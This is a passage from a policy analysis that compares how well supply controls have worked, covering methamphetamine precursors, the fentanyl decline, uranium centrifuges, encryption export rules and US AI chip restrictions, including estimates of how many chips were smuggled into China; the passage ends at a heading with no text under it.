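| Price of methamphetamine | Tripled | 4 months |
| Purity | From 90% to 20% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | −50% | 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | −35% | 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | −50% | 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55 per cent. If users bought half as much at three times the price, the elasticity of demand was about −0.6, close to Becker and colleagues' central estimate for illegal drugs. This calculation is crude because admissions do not measure purchases and the drug had also become weaker. On these figures, users as a group briefly spent about 50 per cent more than before, which may be why Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime.

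Other statistics support the drop in methamphetamine use after the 1995 action better than they support the price rise. An earlier study by Cunningham and Liu had credited precursor rules in 1989, 1995 and 1997 with sharp drops in hospital admissions in three western states. Reuter and Caulkins, responding to that study, checked a national price series and found no increase in 1995. A quarterly average would blur a spike that lasted less than four months, but it should not completely hide a tripling, so the size of the price rise is in some doubt. In the year after the action, though, hospital emergency departments across the country recorded 31 per cent fewer cases involving methamphetamine and 6 per cent more involving other drugs. In San Diego, the share of arrested men who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41 per cent in 1994 to 29 per cent in 1996.

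The evidence for the 1989 and 1997 rules is weaker. Emergency cases involving other drugs fell by a quarter after the 1989 rule, while the American and Colombian governments were attacking the cocaine trade, so something broader than precursor control was probably having an effect. After the 1997 rule, positive tests among arrested people fell in only one of the five cities with the highest rates.

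Dobkin and Nicosia say the 1995 action was possibly the DEA's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug, in a passage quoted in the Marginal Revolution blog post *The War on Drugs* (2009). They attribute the success to the small number of precursor suppliers and warn that it may be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are less concentrated.

The market recovered because the DEA had shut down some suppliers but others could still sell. *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control*, a paper on the DEA's work in the 1990s, describes traffickers switching to substitute precursors and diverting shipments from other distributors at home and abroad. The Swiss, Czech and Indian governments cooperated closely with the United States, but others were less cooperative. Congress passed further laws in 1996 and 2000, and both exempted tablets sold in blister packs.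 Methamphetamine makers moved to whatever the latest law didn't cover, and eventually many small laboratories were using cold medicines from ordinary shops.

### Limits on cold medicines

Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted the sale of these medicines. They capped the amount a customer could buy and made shops keep the products out of customers' reach. Most also required identification, and 24 made shops record each buyer. A federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006.

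Because the states acted at different times, researchers could make the comparison that the 1995 action did not allow. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) used difference-in-differences with a separate trend for each state, and estimated that the laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36 per cent. Most of the laboratories that disappeared were small, so domestic production fell by less, about 25 per cent.

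The state laws had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine, on positive drug tests at work or in hospital, or on drug arrests. Dobkin and colleagues conclude that users were getting the drug from outside their own state, and the DEA reported rising imports from Mexico at about the same time. Their comparison between states could miss a nationwide effect, because prices would also have risen in states without a law. But with Mexican supply growing, a large national shortage seems unlikely.

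Later, stricter laws that made the medicines available only on prescription produced the same pattern. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found that these laws can reduce the number of small laboratories without affecting the price of methamphetamine. Having fewer home laboratories is still useful because they produce toxic waste, and Dobkin and colleagues count the drop as a success in itself. But the laws did not reduce drug use, and they inconvenienced customers with colds.

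According to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Seizures Continue to Climb in the Midwest* (2019), the 2005 federal act put American producers out of business and Mexican cartels replaced them. Mexico banned both precursors in 2008, and for a while methamphetamine purity and treatment admissions fell in Mexico and Texas. Producers then switched to a method that needs neither chemical, and by the end of 2010 it accounted for 69 per cent of the samples the DEA examined. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites DEA figures showing that the price of a pure gram fell from 152 dollars in 2007 to 66 in 2015, while average purity rose from 56 to 92 per cent.

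These controls may even have helped the larger traffickers by removing their small competitors. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* suggests the same of the Czech Republic, where small producers had supplied most of the market. Precursor limits there increased organised crime's involvement without clearly improving public health.

### The fall in fentanyl deaths after 2023

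Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid far stronger than heroin. Criminal groups in Mexico make it for the American market, largely from Chinese chemicals. American deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, rose more than 25-fold in 15 years to a peak of 76,000 in 2023, according to *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Deaths began to fall in the middle of that year, and by the end of 2024 the annual rate was down by more than a third. The paper suggests that a major disruption of the illegal fentanyl trade caused much of the fall.

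Its argument depends on several measures of supply starting to fall at about the same time as deaths. According to the DEA, the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25 per cent in the spring and summer of 2023 to 11 per cent at the end of 2024. *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*, by Caulkins and Reuter, who also co-wrote the paper, adds that counterfeit pills contained less fentanyl and that the number and weight of seizures dropped despite intense federal enforcement. Reddit posts about a fentanyl "drought" also increased from July 2023, according to PsyPost, until moderators temporarily banned them, and increased again when the ban ended in mid-2024.

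Deaths and measures of drug supply fell in parallel in Canada and the United States, although the two countries have different drug policies. Canada has its own producers, so a problem confined to Mexican producers should have had little effect there. A shortage of precursors would affect both countries at once, because both depend on suppliers in China. Vangelov and colleagues therefore suggest that the Chinese government's actions against precursor sellers caused the declines.

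This last step has the least evidence. Reuter called the paper "a bit speculative" in Fortune's *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years* (2026), and little is known about what China did. Midgette and Reuter (2026), in *Exploring the sources of the decline in US drug overdoses*, concede that critics, including Felbab-Brown, doubt that China took effective action before June 2023. In reply, they cite the DEA, which reported in 2025 that many Mexican producers were having trouble getting key precursors. But the DEA's statement concerns 2024, so it cannot show what started the fall a year earlier.

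### Disputes over the purity data

*Fentanyl purity and overdose decline* (Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues, 2026) offers the most detailed criticism, testing the claim region by region. If purity drives deaths, the two should rise and fall together. Between July 2022 and September 2023, the DEA's figure for national purity doubled from 12.8 to 25.8 per cent. Over the same period, fentanyl deaths per person fell by 45 per cent in the Midwest, 20 per cent in the Northeast and 15 per cent in the South, and rose by 9 per cent in the West. In these data, national deaths had already begun to fall while purity was still near its peak.

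Dasgupta and colleagues also point out that any two series that rise and then fall will be correlated. The *Science* paper had reported a correlation of 0.37 between purity and deaths. They found stronger correlations between deaths and both inflation (0.63) and consumer confidence (−0.73), neither of which can cause overdoses directly. Both changed sign once they removed the shared trends. In the months when purity was falling, purity was still related to deaths in the Northeast and Midwest, but not clearly in the South or West.

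The criticism seriously undermines the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated its testing on large wholesale seizures, which tend to be purer, so the national average could change even if street drugs did not. The DEA itself warned against reading the numbers as the *Science* paper did. But the same flaw weakens the regional test. If wholesale samples inflated the 2023 figures, purity may not have doubled on the street, and the fact that deaths didn't follow the doubling is weak evidence about supply.

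The statistical method removes trends because two series can move together by chance, but a shortage that lasts a year is itself a trend, so the method also removes part of the effect it is meant to detect. Each regional model had only 12 to 15 months of data and could easily have missed a real relationship. Between October 2023 and September 2024, monthly fentanyl death rates fell by 44 to 49 per cent in all four regions, which suggests a common cause but doesn't identify it. Dasgupta and colleagues themselves note that researchers usually associate rapid falls in overdoses with supply disruptions, and gradual ones with changes in treatment, behaviour or population.

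The drug-user magazine Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* raises a different objection, that weaker drugs do not mean fewer drugs on sale. This is correct, but the distinction matters less for overdoses than it seems, because a dealer short of fentanyl can put less into each bag instead of raising the price, and a user who buys the usual number of bags then takes a smaller dose. The magazine's warning about Reddit is stronger, because the people who post there are not typical users and one complaint can prompt others.

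### Other explanations for the fall

Donald Burke and Hawre Jalal, public health researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, had earlier traced a dip in American overdose deaths in 2018 to Chinese rules on carfentanil, a stronger relative of fentanyl. That work helped inspire the *Science* paper, but they now favour a different explanation for the later decline. According to a Cato Institute post on their reply, overdose deaths had followed a steady exponential curve since at least the late 1970s. The pandemic pushed deaths above the curve by disrupting treatment, jobs and incomes, and the recent fall brought them back towards it. Burke and Jalal also suggest that the pandemic brought forward the deaths of the most vulnerable users, leaving fewer people at high risk. They do not rule out a shortage as one of several causes.

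A return to trend cannot be the whole explanation. Friedman, Palamar and colleagues (2026), in *US overdose mortality saw first drop below the Jalal-Burke exponential growth curve*, found that deaths in 2024 fell well below the projected curve, the first large drop below it. Deaths brought forward by the pandemic could explain some of this, because a population that has lost its most vulnerable members should have fewer deaths for a time. Midgette and Reuter are doubtful, however. Fentanyl had already badly affected New York City by 2019, yet the city's drug deaths rose from 1,497 that year to 3,026 in 2022. Estimates of the number of users at risk nationwide are also too uncertain to show whether that number fell.

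Naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, is another popular explanation for the fall in deaths, since Americans could buy it without a prescription from March 2023. Midgette and Reuter find that it probably saved lives but doubt that it contributed much to the fall. An early study found that only about 9 per cent of pharmacies stocked it. Among ambulance calls involving naloxone, the share of patients who had received it before the crew arrived rose only from about 16 to 20 per cent between early 2022 and early 2025. The number of such calls dropped by 25 to 30 per cent, which suggests that fewer people were overdosing. Canada made the drug available without a prescription in 2016, but deaths there fell at about the same time as in the United States.

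Users may also have become more cautious because the drugs changed. Dealers increasingly mixed fentanyl with xylazine, a veterinary sedative that can cause severe skin wounds and whose effects naloxone does not reverse. In one interview study in two Midwestern cities, 46 of 52 people with recent experience of overdose reversal said they had used less, changed how they took the drug, or stopped. If this happened widely, the change in supply reduced deaths by reducing demand, which is a different mechanism from a shortage of precursors.

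Midgette and Reuter report that overdose deaths without fentanyl have stayed at about 21,000 to 22,000 a year since 2018. This is the best evidence that something specific happened to fentanyl, because a general social recovery should have reduced those deaths too. Dasgupta and colleagues cite falling deaths from stimulants as a sign of a wider recovery after the pandemic, but many stimulant deaths also involve fentanyl. A fentanyl shortage therefore probably explains a substantial part of the fall in overdose deaths, though its exact share is unknown, and the case that Chinese enforcement caused the shortage is much weaker. Reuter has a stake in this conclusion because he co-wrote the *Science* paper, but the death counts do not depend on the disputed purity data.

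### How long a disruption lasts

The effects of past precursor controls faded when producers found another supplier, chemical or country. Supply recovered faster when more of these alternatives were available. The cold-medicine laws barely affected users because Mexican methamphetamine could replace the lost production almost at once. Recovery was slower in 1995, when new supplies took months to arrive, and after Mexico's ban, when producers had to change their method. Some users may have quit for good during the 1995 shortage, but too few to keep hospital admissions from returning to near their old level.

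The fentanyl decline has lasted longer. Midgette and Reuter, writing in August 2026, put overdose deaths from all drugs at about 110,000 in the 12 months to June 2023 and 72,000 in the 12 months to August 2025. Deaths were still far below their peak after 26 months, whereas the 1995 methamphetamine market had nearly recovered after 18. Experts had expected a shorter decline because producers still had access to other chemicals and methods, according to Driscoll (2026) in *Study*, the University of Maryland's announcement of the *Science* paper. The researchers have no explanation for the longer decline, according to the Partnership to End Addiction, an American charity. By January 2026 the decline was slowing, and Reuter and his colleagues thought producers in Canada and Mexico might have found new sources. The Cato Institute post names India and Myanmar as possible suppliers and warns that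 producers may turn to nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids that needs different precursors.

Even a short disruption can be worthwhile. Reuter and Caulkins argue that researchers should measure the total effect over time rather than its initial peak. If hospital admissions fell by half in 1995 and returned steadily to normal over 18 months, the action prevented four and a half months' worth of normal admissions. A permanent cut of 5 per cent would take seven and a half years to prevent the same number. The drawbacks also have to be added up over time. Closing a few rogue suppliers in 1995 caused lawful customers little trouble, whereas the cold-medicine rules still inconvenience buyers long after traffickers have adapted.

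For fentanyl the possible benefit is much larger. If the annual rate of overdose deaths fell steadily from 110,000 to 72,000 over those 26 months, about 41,000 fewer people died than if the rate had stayed at its peak. A shortage that caused only a quarter of this reduction would have saved about 10,000 lives, even if the market later recovered completely. A recovery would be dangerous, though, because users are slow to adjust when opioids become stronger, and those used to weaker fentanyl would be more likely to overdose.

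## Export controls on uranium enrichment and on encryption

Drug makers got around precursor controls by finding another supplier or another method. A government that wants nuclear weapons can do the same, with a national budget and perhaps a decade to do it. Since the 1950s, supplier states have tried to stop such governments from buying uranium enrichment equipment. Until about 2000, the United States also restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. The encryption controls covered software and mathematics, which anyone who has them can copy.

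### Denying the centrifuge

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that a bomb needs in much higher concentration. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier isotope drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in U-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant links many of them in a *cascade*.

Burr (2015), introducing a set of declassified American documents, describes an early attempt to block the spread of enrichment technology. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three low-capacity centrifuges from a firm in occupied West Germany, and the occupying powers refused permission at Washington's request. Brazil got the machines a few years later, after the occupation ended. By 1960 a State Department expert considered them slightly obsolete and no great worry.

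By then a better design had appeared, and American officials worried that other countries would use it. A study that year by Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated that Germany or Sweden would need about five years to produce bomb material with centrifuges, and Israel or Brazil six and a half. Cuba or Egypt would need eight years and an industrial country's help. A small plant would need about four megawatts of power, compared with hundreds or thousands for the older method, so it would be far easier to hide. In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands reached a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify their centrifuge research. The commission's chairman, John McCone, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it worth trying.

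Secrecy around centrifuge designs held for about 15 years. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs from the Netherlands, and his organisation bought the parts through secret networks and later supplied Iran. Supplier states extended their controls from secrets to goods. After India's nuclear test in 1974 they formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of equipment and on conditions for exporting it. In 2004 the UN Security Council required every country to control such trade.

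### Could states have built it anyway?

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT engineer who once advised the State Department, thinks these controls stopped mattering long ago for basic centrifuges. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that nearly every state can now make the simple centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or controlled materials, because the design has stayed the same while ordinary engineering has improved. Kemp estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might cost as little as $20 million and fit in a school cafeteria, in a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025).

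His main evidence is historical. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that 14 countries succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where 13 of 20 states built enrichment facilities without outside help. Some programmes were tiny. Australia's began with two engineers and had no more than six researchers in its first three years.

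Most of the countries that mastered the centrifuge, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp infers that they held back for political reasons. They had close ties with the United States that a weapon would have damaged, few of them faced a serious threat, and most had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. If he is right, the small number of nuclear powers is weak evidence of how well export controls work, because most states were not trying to get past the controls.

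Kemp's evidence is much better on what states could do than on why they stopped. His article, as Jenkins quotes it, leaves the causes of abstinence to later research. Kemp also accepts that controls still limit the spread of high-performance centrifuges and of other routes to the bomb, and that they can add to the difficulties of governments that run research badly. Libya failed partly for that reason, and possibly Iraq did too. A list of states with working centrifuges tends to leave out any that looked at the cost and never started, which are the states on which denial would have worked best.

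The harder objection is that the states that most wanted bombs did not behave as we would expect from Kemp's argument. Pakistan and Iran both relied heavily on foreign designs and parts. ExportControls.info's *Preventing Illegal Exports* concludes that enrichment programmes have generally needed more foreign assistance than programmes to separate plutonium, the other bomb material. But a state that bought a part abroad may still have been able to make it. An expert panel convened by the Wisconsin Project, an American non-proliferation group, heard that Iraqi engineers chose foreign equipment despite the expense and the risk of detection, because their superiors were less likely to punish them if an imported part failed.

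### What denial cost Iran

The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Atomic Archive* reports that panel's findings on Iran, the best-documented case. In 2018 Israel seized about 55,000 pages of Iranian records, which describe Project Amad, a 1999–2003 plan to make five warheads. The panel concluded that export controls had slowed the programme and raised its cost but could not stop a determined country. Controls also forced Iran into actions that exposed the programme, since each attempt to buy on the black market risked alerting someone. The panel acknowledged that estimating the length of the delay would involve speculation.

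Iran adapted much as the methamphetamine producers did. It bought goods just below the controlled specifications, and up to two dozen foreigners helped with its weapons work. According to the Washington Institute, Iran began using carbon fibre in its advanced centrifuges when sanctions cut off the steel it preferred. Israeli officials say Iran could make several key items at home, although some panellists doubted that it could make them well or in quantity.

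If Kemp is right about basic machines, export controls can catch states that buy equipment but will rarely detect one that builds everything itself from ordinary materials. Iran had real industry and still bought abroad, which suggests that few governments in a hurry choose the slower, safer route of building everything themselves. The controls did some good against those governments and burdened lawful trade only modestly.

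The panel thought it likely that Iran's leaders were confident of their engineers and worried mainly about the political, economic and perhaps military consequences of going ahead. The leaders stopped Project Amad in 2003 and redirected the work, which the panel took as a sign that outside events could influence them. A delay is useful mostly because it leaves time for outside pressure.

### Pressure and offers

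In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of US sanctions has deterred some countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The record of sanctions actually imposed leaves out these successes, and most countries that were already building weapons when the United States sanctioned them carried on. Suppose ten governments consider a weapons programme and the threat of sanctions deters eight. The two that go ahead are the ones that care least about sanctions, so they continue after being sanctioned, and counting only sanctioned programmes gives a success rate of zero.

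Miller found that states that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. In his thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), he adds that the threat can even halt an existing programme if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His cases are Taiwan and Pakistan.

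Critics in a discussion published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, object that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in the same years as the sanctions laws were passed. Either could explain a fall in new programmes, and Miller's statistics cannot fully separate their effects. The threat of sanctions may also be losing its force. CNAS (2019), an American think tank, argued that Washington had punished Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea even when they took steps to limit their programmes, which gives other governments less reason to comply.

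Governments also used inducements to reduce demand. Bell (2023) credits American policy with persuading Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the nuclear weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union, and with using other states' reliance on American civil nuclear technology as leverage. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center recommended offering new nuclear states attractive alternatives to their own enrichment plants, because they regard a flat denial as an attack on their sovereignty. Heroin users and bootleggers received no comparable offers. Such offers are possible in the nuclear case because there are few buyers and each has a government that can sign an agreement.

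### Agreement among suppliers

The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe emphasizes supply in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She argues that nuclear weapons spread when suppliers compete, because buyers can play them off against one another for better prices and looser conditions, and that they spread less when great powers impose a cartel. Seven states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974 (about one every four years), two between 1975 and 1990 (one every eight years), and one in the 24 years from 1991 to 2014.

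The pattern fits both her theory and Miller's. A reviewer for ISSF attributes the pattern to the gradual growth of treaties, supplier groups and weapon-free zones. Data from three periods and ten states cannot distinguish between explanations that all predict a decline. Her account works better than Kemp's for the early years, when countries such as India got much of what they needed through open trade, and governments that wanted to stop this had to persuade other sellers.

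The Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc depended on the same kind of persuasion. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to agree on lists of strategic goods they would not sell to communist countries. It had no treaty, and any member could block an exception. The controls worked best on goods that only a few Western firms made. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) mentions the American restrictions of the 1970s on high-performance computers. Soviet industry, which copied IBM designs, stayed years behind. The controls worked badly when Washington acted alone. In 1982 it tried to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the firms to honour their contracts, and President Reagan dropped the measure within months. A few firms could also do lasting damage.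 In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers suited to making quieter submarine propellers, and the sale came to light only years later. CoCom closed in 1994, when its members no longer had a common enemy.

### Encryption as a munition

CoCom also covered encryption, but in 1991 it freed most mass-market encryption software from control. The United States kept stricter rules. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to export it, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on each application. From 1992, companies could export ordinary software quickly if its keys had no more than 40 bits.

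A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A thousand computers that each test a million keys a second would try them all in about 18 minutes. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same machines would need about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, used computers at his workplace to break a message encrypted with Netscape's 40-bit browser in about eight days, which showed how little protection the export limit left.

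By then strong encryption was already abroad. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. Users posted it on the internet, and it spread to other countries within days. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charges. The rules also treated printed books differently from disks. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and released it lawfully outside the United States.

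Industry groups collected evidence that the controls were mostly hurting American sellers. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, began surveying foreign encryption products in 1993 and found hundreds. The last survey, which researchers at George Washington University published with the firm's staff in 1999, counted 805 products from 35 countries, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The counts don't show how many people used the products or how well they worked, but any foreign government or criminal group that wanted strong encryption could get it.

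President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more lenient rules at the end of 1996. For two years the government offered companies easier exports of 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for officials to recover keys. Few customers wanted products with key recovery, and most allied governments would not require it. In January 2000 new rules let companies export retail encryption of any strength after a single technical review, except to a few sanctioned countries. Exporting published source code required little more than notifying the government.

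The controls did achieve something in the meantime, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software. Netscape made a strong browser for Americans and a weak one for everybody else, and the strong one was hard enough to get that many Americans used the weak one too. For most of the 1990s, then, the NSA could probably break the encryption on a great deal of ordinary traffic. How much intelligence this produced is secret, so the benefit is impossible to judge, but some of the harm is known. Many web servers kept accepting export-strength keys for compatibility, and in 2015, 15 years after the rules had gone, researchers showed that attackers could force connections to fall back on those keys.

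The encryption rules had little effect on the determined buyers they targeted and mainly weakened protection for people who had no reason to hide. In drug markets, by contrast, heavy users usually buy the most and are hurt most by a shortage.

### Copying and rebuilding

Most of the difference between these cases comes from whether someone who has the controlled item can copy it cheaply, and whether a buyer who cannot get it can build an equivalent within the period that matters.

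Encryption fails the first test completely, because a single copy of PGP abroad could be copied a million times, and seizing any of those copies would have achieved nothing. A centrifuge passes, since a state with one machine still has to manufacture the next thousand. The centrifuge's design fails because it can be copied, as Khan showed, but the design alone did not give Pakistan a working plant, and Khan had to spend years buying parts.

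The second test depends on what the restricting government hopes will happen during the delay. The six and a half years that Union Carbide estimated for Brazil, or the eight for Egypt, would be a long time for a government trying to negotiate with them, but short for one that hoped to keep them non-nuclear for good. Since a bomb keeps its military value for decades, a delay helps mainly if the buyer changes its mind. When a technology improves quickly, a control can succeed even if the buyer still wants the technology, but only while the leaders keep improving theirs. The Soviet Union eventually got the computers that CoCom denied it, or copies of them, but by then Western armies had better ones.

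### How far the AI comparison holds

Writers on AI policy often draw on the nuclear example. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that take lessons from it. Several treat advanced chips as the equivalent of *fissile material*, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed to make a nuclear bomb, and propose that a group of supplier states restrict them. Chips cannot be copied the way software can, and very few firms can make them. The main uncertainty is how fast China can produce its own versions of the chips it cannot buy, which has to be judged from evidence on its chip industry.

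The comparison with uranium is weaker here because the computing needed to match a given AI model falls as methods improve, while a bomb of a given design needs a roughly fixed amount of enriched uranium that ingenuity cannot reduce very far. Khlaaf and colleagues dismiss rules based on amounts of computing because developers can produce equally capable replicas with much less. That goes too far, because the cost of staying at the leading edge still rises. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the increase at two to three and a half times a year, and say two countries control about 90 per cent of the relevant computing power. A shortage of chips could therefore keep a rival behind the leaders for some time. It is much less likely to keep a rival permanently below a fixed level of danger, which is the aim of non-proliferation.

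Trained models resemble encryption more than uranium because their parameters are files, and those of open-weight models are already public. Unlike Zimmermann, a company that runs a model on its own servers and never hands over the file can cut users off, though not always selectively. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Netscape's weak browser had spread to Americans for a similar reason.

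Hatz defends the nuclear comparison against critics who say the technologies are too different. She argues that it gives writers a vocabulary for rivalry and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It also provides warnings, and finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. One work she reviews notes that Soviet spies got through the security of the wartime bomb project, and concludes that secrecy would give a leading AI developer little time. Another discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under the control of an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way of preserving the American lead, and the same work predicts that rivals will see AI proposals that lock in one country's advantage the same way.

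Nuclear history is worth studying, but the small number of nuclear powers is not evidence that chip controls will work. The number stayed small largely because states that could have built weapons decided against it. Nuclear weapons earn no profit, and a country that seeks them can lose trade and allies. Companies and governments want AI because they expect to profit from it, and no treaty requires them to give it up. Enrichment controls were never tested against demand that strong and widespread. Encryption controls faced such demand in the 1990s, when millions of people began to shop and bank online, and the US government abandoned them within a decade.

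## US controls on AI chips for China: smuggling, rented computing and enforcement

US controls on AI chips have faced strong commercial demand from the start, and the government has had to keep rewriting them. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the performance limits, so BIS tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover them. BIS also extended the controls to countries in the Middle East and to companies abroad with headquarters in China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The government restricted Nvidia's next compliant chip, the H20, in April 2025, then allowed it again in July.

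In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and took 18 months to replace it. Meanwhile, companies in Singapore and neighbouring countries could buy advanced chips without a licence, unless they had a Chinese parent. Exporters were unsure whether that last condition still applied, so BIS had to confirm it in June 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026).

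The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer's parent company is American. It also requires one for chips going to any foreign data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The sequence resembles the American rules on methamphetamine precursors, where each law covered the gap left by the one before. But the government has also loosened some controls, and since early 2026 it has granted some licences for Chinese firms to buy the H200, a stronger chip than the H20.

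### How many chips got through

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China and 3 per cent of the world's. The smuggled share of China's total would be about a fifth at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. These figures exclude chips that Chinese firms rented in other countries.

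Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, one based on chips diverted from the lawful supply chain and the other on chips reaching buyers in China. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. Epoch AI lowers this figure because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then raises the figure to account for undetected smuggling, which gives an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

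Most of that range comes from the assumed share of smuggling that investigators have found. If 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents arrived and investigators have found a quarter of the trade, which is Epoch AI's central assumption, the total is 520,000. It is 1.3 million if they have found a tenth, and about 163,000 if they have found four fifths. Nobody has measured this rate for chips, so Epoch AI bases its central value on estimates that the authorities detect 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better guide than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender also exposes that person's earlier shipments. This is reasonable for companies that keep invoices.

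Two cases, involving the American server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, make up about nine tenths of the alleged total. Very large schemes are probably easier to notice than small ones. If investigators have already found the largest, less remains undetected than one would estimate by assuming the same detection rate for schemes of all sizes. But a single undiscovered scheme as large as either of these would add more than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

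The resale estimate starts from the grey market in China, where vendors trade these chips fairly openly because Chinese law does not forbid it. In 2024 reporters for one American newspaper found roughly 70 sellers, and reporters for another found nearly 100. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, which range from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then divides by 0.82 to include buyers who arrange their own imports, assuming that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers. For example, 75 sellers moving 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips, which implies a total of about 146,000 for the year. The method gives a cumulative estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

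The two intervals overlap, as intervals this wide almost always would. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the interval and slightly raises the median, because both distributions have a long upper tail. The narrowing is justified to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. A few brokers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

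Two earlier estimates are lower. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS put the number for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with an interval from 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their figure into 2025. In H100-equivalents, the median estimates are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
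| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Much of the gap comes from assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI thinks that more of the 2024 chips were H100s and H200s and fewer were older A100s, and that about half of the 2025 chips were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. All three estimates fall within each other's intervals, but they do not confirm one another, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took its range for sales per vendor from CNAS.

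Public records are better evidence of how restricted chips reach China than of how many do. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Those shipments are worth about 0.5% of the $2.5 billion at issue in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the trade, because it includes only chips that documents mention by name. The university purchases show that institutions with links to the Chinese defence industry could still get restricted chips three years after the controls began.

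### The H20 ban as a test

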